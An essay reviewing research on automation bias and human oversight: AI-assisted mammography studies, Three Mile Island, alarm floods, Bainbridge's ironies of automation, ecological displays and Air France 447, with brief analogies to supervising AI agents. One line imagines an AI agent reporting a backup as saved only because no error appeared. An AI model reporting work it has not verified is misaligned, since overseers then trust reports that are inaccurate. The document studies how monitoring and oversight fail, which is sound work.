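Radiologists can also miss something very large. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules, small bright spots that may be cancer. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five frames. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

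Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. A person looking for bright nodules had good reason to ignore dark shapes like the gorilla, which also had no medical importance. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that researchers have also used unexpected findings that do matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. The same review notes that finding one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice another.

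Expertise may make people more likely to miss things they aren't looking for. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts missed it more often than novices did when it was large. They take this as a mark of skill, because analysts have learned to ignore whatever doesn't help them match prints. That seems right, and it also explains how radiologists can sense cancer from an image that doesn't show it, yet miss a visible gorilla. They have learned from thousands of cases which textures go with cancer, but those cases gave them no practice at spotting gorillas.

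### The trouble with rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's ordinary caseload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test session. The two settings differ in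 other ways, since no patient is waiting for the result of a test session, but laboratory studies also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

One explanation is that people use a stricter criterion for calling a case abnormal, which makes sense when almost every case is normal. Another is that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row may sometimes give that answer out of habit before they can stop themselves.

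Either way, radiologists' results on a test set full of cancers are a poor guide to how many they would miss in practice. The half-second experiments used such sets, as do most experiments on how AI affects radiologists, because at realistic cancer rates researchers would need thousands of mammograms to get a handful of cancers. A hospital could measure its real miss rate by planting known cancers among its routine cases, as this study in effect did.

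### Wrong advice from a computer

Long before the current generation of AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection programs that marked suspicious spots on the image. Because cancer is rare, nearly all the marks were false, and radiologists got used to dismissing them, including the correct ones. The breast radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that hospitals in the United States adopted the programs widely, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. Newer systems are right much more often, which gives radiologists more reason to trust them and makes automation bias the bigger worry.

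The best-known measurement comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a category for each mammogram on the standard scale of suspicion, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

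| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are large, but they overstate the harm. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so some of the gap must come from the help that correct suggestions gave them. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time on difficult cases would also be a poor one, and radiologists would probably learn to distrust it after using it for a month.

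*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without a real commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the system had got wrong. In 14 cases it had failed to mark a cancer, and in another 14 it had marked something on the mammogram of a healthy woman.

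For cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of these cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is harder to guard against than a false mark, which gives the reader a spot to examine.

Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this drop and writes that the search contracted. But the rate fell by only about 6%, which seems too little to account for so many misses. Some readers may have looked right at the lesion and decided it was harmless because the computer had not marked it.

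With AI, readers also called back fewer of the healthy women the system had marked, although simply following its suggestions should have led them to call back more. Their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. With AI, only two did, even though the system put three marks on it. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35% or lower, which perhaps reassured the readers. Since readers using AI were less ready to call back women with and without cancer, at least part of the lost sensitivity could be due to a stricter criterion. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes that the readers also had little experience of working with AI.

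A common suggestion is that radiologists should form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Pesapane recommends this to trainees, but his own group's experiment only weakly supports it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's recommendations shifted by one category by the researchers. Radiologists followed the AI's advice in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw it first, and switched to the wrong answer in 33.9% when they saw it after forming their own opinion.

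Both figures fell by about half when the radiologists were shown a heatmap of the regions behind the AI's recommendation. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the drop.

Experience offers some protection, but how much varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. They knew what the harmless features looked like, and the mark showed them where to check. Experience helped less in the British mammography study, where there was no mark to check.

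### A trial with more than 100,000 women

None of this evidence shows what happens to patients when a screening service adopts AI. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. They saw the score from the start, but first read the images without the system's marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then read them with the marks. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

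Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, those who scored 10 had one detected cancer for every 14 examinations, compared with one for every 5,000 among those who scored 1 to 7.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, which concerns interval cancers, meaning cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the number of cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw numbers of interval cancers.

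| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group did at least as well on every measure, with 44% fewer readings. This is much stronger evidence than any of the reader experiments, because the women were ordinary patients and cancer was as rare as usual.

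Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have become apparent within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may well help. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were the more dangerous high-grade type.

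### Why the trial and the experiments can both be right

The trial could have had a good result even if automation bias affected its radiologists. Suppose an AI system misses ten of every 100 cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those ten falls by 32 percentage points because the system didn't mark them, as in the British study. The radiologists would then miss about three more cancers. If the system's marks and scores help them find four more among the other 90, they still find more cancers overall. The British study used cases chosen so that the system missed 14 of the 40 cancers, which made its failures easier to study but makes the results a poor estimate of its overall effect.

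In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and looked at the lesion for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), and their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the AI marks the right places. A radiologist whose attention follows the marks will have less attention left for a cancer the AI hasn't marked.

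The Swedish researchers also wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI." A radiologist who opens a case with a score of 10 knows that the chance of cancer is about 7%, instead of well under 1%, and should therefore miss fewer cancers. With a low score, the same radiologist should raise fewer false alarms. This uses the prevalence effect, since the sorting makes cancer more common in the high-score pile, which holds most of the cancers. The second reader's time also goes to that pile. In the low-score pile, the radiologist has even more reason than usual to expect no cancer.

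Most cancers that both the AI and the single radiologist missed would have surfaced later as interval cancers. The trial found no increase in these, although its margin of error allows for up to 18% more. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effects of the scores and the number of readers, so it doesn't show whether radiologists did worse on the cancers that the AI missed.

In the trial, a radiologist looked at the whole mammogram regardless of its risk score. A summary such as "no suspicious findings, risk 3 out of 10" would have left out the image, including the texture that radiologists pick up in half a second and any lesion the system had missed. The trial therefore supports giving people a machine's opinion alongside the raw data and using it to decide where they spend their time, but it doesn't support showing them the opinion alone.

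The radiologists may also come to use the system differently. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of its safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much, whether or not they lose some of their skill after years of working with AI. The readers in the trial looked at each image before they saw any marks. A clinic that showed the marks from the start to save a few seconds would be using a procedure that the trial did not test.

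## Control rooms, where instruments stand between operator and plant

Unlike the radiologists in the Swedish trial, who could always look at the whole mammogram, the operators of a nuclear reactor can't look inside it while it runs. The closest they get to a raw signal is an instrument reading, and a designer has already decided what to measure and where to put the dial. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a few such decisions helped turn an ordinary malfunction into the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, published a detailed account that October.

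### The light and the valve

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. The water has to stay liquid, so a tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure up with a cushion of steam above a pool of water. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure gets too high.

Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened as it should, and after eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close. The power that held it open went off, and so did a light on the control panel, but the valve had stuck and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of what it held, much of it through the valve.

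The light depended on the electric power to the valve, so it went out when the control system commanded the valve to close. No instrument on the panel directly measured the valve's position. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut. That was a sensible inference, because a valve of this kind normally closes when it loses power, but on the panel it looked like a direct reading.

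A derived indicator like this is almost always right, so people forget that it is derived. The same thing can happen when an AI agent sees no error from a save command and reports that it has saved a backup. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a more direct indication of whether relief valves were open. But a switch that senses a valve's position can also jam, so operators still need a second kind of evidence to compare it with.

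### How the crew explained the other readings

The crew at Three Mile Island had evidence that the relief valve was open. The pipe from the valve was hot, and one of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor remembered readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe usually ran hot. The relief valve had also just opened, and the supervisor expected the pipe to take a while to cool. Both explanations were plausible, and the crew dismissed the temperature.

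The most damaging reading came from the pressurizer's water-level gauge, which was working correctly. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so operators judged this from the pressurizer level. With the valve at the top open, water rose into the pressurizer as steam escaped. After about five and a half minutes the coolant began to boil, and steam bubbles in the reactor pushed still more water upwards. The gauge showed the pressurizer filling while the system as a whole was losing water.

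The operators' training had stressed that they must not let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would have trouble controlling the pressure. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started adding water, but the operators soon shut one down and cut back the flow from the other. The commission concluded that if the operators had left this emergency cooling on, the accident would have been relatively insignificant.

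The operators' frame was a reactor with too much water. Neither the falling pressure nor an alarm for high water in the reactor building's sump fit that frame. Like the trainee nurse who turned up the incubator, they responded in a way that would have been sensible if their frame had been right. They were not unusually careless. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the emergency water after a relief valve stuck open, but that reactor was running at low power and the crew found the valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn operators, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island.

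At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it. The commission also mentioned speculation that a telephone question from the reactor company's representative had prompted it. In either case, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours explaining the readings, just as newcomers broke a crew's fixation in the studies.

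By then the core was badly damaged, but the people in charge still had trouble believing it. The plant's computer printed question marks instead of any core temperature above 700°F. When technicians took measurements by hand, some came out above 2,000°F and others were implausibly low, so the engineers distrusted the whole set. Like the nurse who arranged a different measurement when she distrusted her test strips, the engineers had a second measurement, but they explained that away too.

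### Too many correct alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. The crew took eight minutes to discover that valves on both backup feedwater lines were shut, although two lights showed this correctly. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other.

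Many of these alarms were true, so they pose a different problem from the false alarms studied in signal detection theory. A single serious fault pushes dozens of pressures, temperatures and flows out of their normal range, and each one sets off a correct alarm. The operators already know that something is badly wrong, and the alarms together make it harder to work out what.

Computer screens did not solve this problem. In 1994 an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, or one every two or three seconds. The cause was again a valve in the wrong position. It was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain.

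Filtering the alarms is an obvious answer. If a pump stops, the flow beyond it will be low, so software can hold back the low-flow alarm and show only the pump alarm. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on people who work with automatic systems, says that operators of a large process can't find the right part of the plant quickly without alarms. She would prefer to add some automatic analysis of them, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people.

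The designer of an alarm filter has to decide in advance which alarms follow from which faults. If the software identifies the wrong cause, it may hide the evidence against that diagnosis. A simple filter, which only removes expected alarms, also doesn't show when one of them is missing. Suppose the panel reports that a pump has stopped, but no low-flow alarm follows. The report may be false and the pump still running. Software that also marks missing alarms could prompt the operator to check. There is a good case for filtering, provided that operators can restore the full list when the software's explanation stops making sense.

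### The pulp mill on a screen

Operators at Three Mile Island had always depended on instruments, whereas the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied people who lost direct contact with their work partway through their careers. For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she interviewed workers at several companies that were bringing in computers, including three paper mills.

Pulp-mill operators had learned to judge the state of the pulp by smell and sight, and some could estimate how damp a roll was by slapping it. Others judged the condition of paper coming off a dry roller by how static electricity affected their hair. *Cellulose and Silicon*, from the trade column Nip Impressions, adds that some older machine tenders tasted paper to estimate its ash content, and that workers beat the reel with a stick to find hard and soft spots. Like the radiologists with their half-second glimpse,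 few such skilled workers could have told a designer which cues to keep.

When the company moved these operators into a control room, they had to run the process from numbers. One worker compared it to "driving down the highway with your lights out". In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones collects passages from the book about people who felt they could no longer see or touch their work, and who bluntly mistrusted the electronic data.

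Other operators came to rely on the computer so completely that they couldn't recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it appeared on their screens, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Both mistrust and overreliance are to be expected when people can't easily compare a number with the thing it describes, because they have to accept or reject the number as a whole.

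The screens also gave operators data from the whole mill for the first time. A person standing beside one machine can smell the pulp there but can't see how a change at one stage affects another an hour later. Operators could now look for such patterns, and some found the job more interesting. It was also cleaner and safer. They needed what Zuboff called intellective skill, the ability to reason explicitly from symbols to the process behind them. She blamed some disappointing results on operators not using the data to notice things, explore or experiment. This was partly because managers had installed the computers to replace labour and had not taught people to use the information.

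Her interviews show what the change felt like and make it plausible that operators missed things they would once have noticed. They don't measure how often this happened or compare it with the problems that the new data helped people catch.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. This removes the easy parts of the job and leaves operators with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes the hardest part, taking over when something goes wrong.

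They also lose the practice they need for the hardest part of the job. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This fine timing fades without use, so a skilled operator who has spent a long time watching may perform more like a novice when taking over. By then the process is probably behaving strangely, and the operator has to work out whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Studies of pilots and doctors have measured how much skill people lose.

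Knowing the plant's present state is a separate problem. People who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to form predictions and partial plans, more than to collect readings. Someone who has only been watching for alarms lacks those predictions and plans, and may have to act before there is time to form them.

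Bainbridge doubts that people can do the watching either. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the job, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

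Her argument about checking a computer's decisions is the closest to scalable oversight. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the person should overrule it when they disagree. She calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task. As a partial remedy, she suggests making the computer use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

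She also applies the argument to good displays. People remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning, so a display that is effortless to take in might teach operators less of what they need to know about the plant in an emergency. She makes clear that this is speculation, and in much of the rest of the paper she reasons from other people's studies. Some of those studies favour automation. In one, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they had time to think.

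Bainbridge concludes that the automated systems that work well and rarely need human intervention may require the most spending on training, because daily work doesn't prepare operators for the times when they must intervene.

### Operators who finish the design

In the vigilance experiments, people watch a quiet display on which something rare eventually happens. Roth notes in *Finishing the Interface Design* that people commonly imagine normal operation of a nuclear plant the same way. She and her colleagues examined this in field studies of operators at two plants with different control rooms, reported in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (Mumaw et al., 2000).

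They found that control rooms are busy even during normal operation. A nuclear plant has so many parts that some are always broken, under test or out for maintenance, and this causes alarms and odd readings. The operators' main difficulty was picking out the readings worth pursuing. A lit alarm might mean trouble, or only that someone was repairing a pump. To tell which, an operator had to know what was going on in the plant that day, including which sensors were faulty.

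Operators therefore worked hard to build their own picture of the plant. They compared instruments and asked people out in the plant to check things. They also altered the control room to suit the day. If one chart recorder mattered more than usual, an operator might leave its door open to distinguish it from the identical ones beside it. An operator could also set an alarm to go off earlier, as a reminder to do something. Roth's title refers to this. The operators were adding cues that the designers had not provided, because the designers couldn't know what would matter that day.

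This qualifies Bainbridge's account. Experienced operators actively look for problems rather than waiting for a warning light, at least when the interface gives them ways to do so. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) extended the research to the effect of control-room technology. Interviews at a more modern plant, with more automation and computer displays, showed that operators there had to know more about the interface and do extra work to manage it. On an old panel, every dial has a fixed place and an operator can take in many at once, but on a computer the operator has to know which screen to call up and already have some reason to do so.

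We can't determine from field studies how many faults the operators caught or missed. The studies do suggest what a tidier interface might remove without anyone noticing. A designer who saw the open recorder door might think someone had forgotten to close it.

### Drawing the physics of the plant

Bainbridge points out that automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a constant level. Six litres flow out to the next stage every second, so the controller lets in six. If the tank springs a leak of three litres a second, the controller lets in nine and the level doesn't change. If the inlet can supply at most ten, an operator watching the level will see nothing unusual until the leak exceeds four litres a second and the controller can no longer replace all the water being lost.

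Ecological interface design, whose theory Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, tries to make this kind of fault visible. They argued that designers can prepare alarms and procedures for the faults they foresee, but the most dangerous events are often ones nobody foresaw. Mass and energy are still conserved during an unforeseen fault, so a display should show the relations that ought to hold in a healthy plant, in a form that lets people see a mismatch without calculating.

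For the tank, the relation is the mass balance,

change in stored water = inflow − outflow.

With the leak, the meters show 9 litres a second flowing in and 6 flowing out, so the tank should be gaining 3 litres a second. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. If the two flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold steady. Here the line slants, so the level should be rising, but the operator can see that it isn't. Since water is conserved, either some is leaving by a route that isn't on the diagram or one of the instruments is wrong.

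Unlike a single danger score, such a display highlights how the readings relate and keeps them visible, so an operator who doubts the overall picture can start checking individual readings. After the Milford Haven explosion, the Health and Safety Executive recommended that refineries give operators an overview that included mass balances where appropriate. On the day of the explosion, a mass balance would have shown more going into the vessel than coming out.

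The most relevant experiment tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues compared ecological displays with mimic displays, which show a diagram of the plant's pipes and equipment with readings beside them. The ecological displays markedly helped operators monitor for unanticipated events but made no difference on other kinds of task. This pattern fits the theory and makes it less likely that the ecological displays were simply better drawn. A test limited to routine tasks and familiar faults could therefore have missed the benefit.

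Laboratory results are also mostly encouraging, with one exception that bears on Bainbridge's worry about effortless displays. In the 1990s Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had people run a simulated water-heating process almost daily for six months, using either an ecological display or a conventional diagram. The ecological display could lead to better performance and deeper understanding. But people who just kept its shapes lined up, without thinking about what they stood for, could end up with shallow knowledge and poor performance.

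### When the sensor is wrong

An ecological display depends on its instruments as much as any other display. In the tank example, the same readings could appear without a leak if the outflow meter stuck at six while nine litres a second were leaving. The inflow would still be nine and the level steady, so the operator could tell that something was wrong but not what. A second meter further down the pipe would show which fault it was, because it would read nine if the first meter had failed and six if the tank was leaking.

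Things get worse if the plant has no outflow meter and the software fills the gap. It can calculate the outflow from the other two readings, as

outflow = inflow − change in stored water = 9 − 0 = 9.

The displayed values then balance whether or not there is a leak, because the software has assumed the relation that the operator wants to check. The Three Mile Island light was misleading in a similar but simpler way. On the screen, a calculated value looks the same as the measured ones beside it.

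Reising and Sanderson tested this weakness in 2004 with a simulated pasteurisation plant. People diagnosed failures well with an ecological display when the plant had a full set of sensors. With only the minimum set, the software had to calculate other values from the sensor readings, and the display lost much of its advantage. A company that buys the display without the extra sensors may get a picture that looks convincing but doesn't reveal some of the faults it was meant to show. The display should at least mark which values come from sensors and which the software has calculated.

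### A calculated reading that would have helped

Operators would not necessarily be safer with raw readings alone. The crew at Three Mile Island had gauges for pressure and temperature, and could have worked out from the two readings that the coolant was boiling. At the reactor's normal pressure of a little over 2,100 pounds per square inch, water boils at nearly 650°F, but at 1,300 it boils at a little under 580°F. A coolant temperature of 580°F is therefore safe at the first pressure and a sign of serious trouble at the second, and neither gauge shows the difference by itself.

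After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to have a meter that subtracts the coolant's temperature from its boiling point at the current pressure. Like the valve light, the meter shows a derived value, and it can be wrong if either sensor fails, but the operator can check it against both readings. Such a meter would have shown this margin shrinking to zero within six minutes of the first pump stopping, while the pressurizer gauge still suggested that the reactor had too much water. Without the meter, the crew would have had to work this out from two dials and a table of boiling points while more than a hundred alarms were going off.

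## Airline pilots and endoscopists: whether skill fades while the machine works

Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of practice and of their sense of what the plant is doing. Researchers have since measured these two losses, first in cockpits and more recently in hospitals. If a pilot's mind wanders for ten minutes and they lose track of what the aircraft is doing, they can usually find out by reading the instruments, given a little time. But after ten years of navigating only with a computer, they may be unable to navigate without one, even when fully alert.

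The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and readiness in people who monitor an automated process. Lack of practice can make the problem worse, but people whose skills are intact can have it too.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In half-hour sessions, people steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

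After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while people whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

These people could monitor the system, but they did it badly when they had other work and the system gave them no reason to keep checking it. Psychologists call this complacency. Despite the name, it is a sensible choice, because a busy person has to neglect something and this task seems to run without help. A reviewer who glances at AI agents' summaries between other jobs is making the same choice.

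The result from the single task seems to contradict the vigilance experiments, in which people's attention faded within half an hour. The results probably differ because the simulated system failed far more often than a real autopilot does, so people watching it always had something to find.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review that Parasuraman co-wrote, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

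### How much the person still does

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then continue without it after it failed. Before the failure, the level of automation ranged from none, through versions in which the system advised and the person chose, to one in which the system decided everything.

People with less situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much control they had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route compares the alternatives and remembers why one is better, while someone watching a computer choose can look at the same information without using it.

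Which part of the job the machine takes over also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a control task split into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Automating the last step improved performance most while everything worked, but people recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. People were more aware of the situation and had a lower workload when the choice was automated. Automating a decision therefore doesn't always make people less aware, perhaps because it can free them to watch what is happening.

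### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path.

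A wing stalls when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot who was flying kept raising it, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet. The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start, and it came on again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, it then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

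The copilots recognised that their airspeed readings were unreliable, but they did not carry out the checklist for that problem. The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew either thought the stall warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, so the crew had to work it out from other instruments, including some they had just learned not to trust. The airspeed readings were inconsistent for less than a minute, but by the time they agreed again the aircraft was stalling.

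Then the stall warning stopped, even though the stall had got worse. The computer treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and it could not trigger the warning without a valid angle. An airliner in normal flight never goes that slowly, so the rule must have seemed harmless. But when the copilot later lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to be causing the stall.

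The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. At Three Mile Island, no one questioned what the crew believed until a newcomer arrived, and the captain might have done the same here. But the warning, which was the best cue, stopped within seconds of his arrival. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

The silence could mean that the wing was no longer stalled or that the computer could no longer detect a stall. An AI monitor would be ambiguous in the same way if it showed no flag both when it found nothing wrong and when it failed to read part of a transcript. The investigators recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low speeds, according to the magazine Flying.

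A single accident can't show how much of the crew's trouble came from the sudden handover and how much from lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and kept control. To find out what pilots forget, researchers have to measure the skills of pilots who have not crashed.

### What airline pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was.

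Airline pilots still fly, but they spend much of their time supervising computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. A copilot who worked for the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

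To test handling, the researchers had 16 pilots fly on autopilot, by hand with a display that showed them which way to steer, and by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two said they practised with just the basic instruments at least sometimes, but all 16 flew reasonably well. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases on autopilot and in 5 of 48 cases in each of the two manual conditions, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble during an aborted landing, when they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 14 of 64 cases.

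The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. An airline pilot normally enters the whole route into a computer before departure, and the computer follows it from point to point. The researchers took the computer away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, so they had to notice when the aircraft reached each point and set up the equipment for the next one. All 16 had learned to do this, but none had practised it recently.

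Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune a beacon correctly. But pilots strayed from an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they made this error during the arrival in the hand-flying test, they were off by an average of less than 1,000 feet. The larger errors probably came from forgetting a step or losing track of which one came next, rather than from unsteady flying.

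The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of failed instruments and introduced three failures. In two, the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter was wrong while others in the cockpit still worked, so a pilot could find the fault by comparing them. In the third, the researchers blocked the system that measures air pressure, which made every airspeed indicator wrong in the same way. Comparing the indicators didn't help, so a pilot had to know what speed to expect.

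Casner and colleagues found more frequent and more serious problems with navigation and with recognising failures than with handling the aircraft. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Supervising a machine depends on these skills, since a supervisor has to know what should happen next to notice when it doesn't.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 12% when they flew by hand with the steering display and 7% when they had only the basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they stay engaged in supervising, for instance by checking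 the computer's calculations against rough ones of their own.

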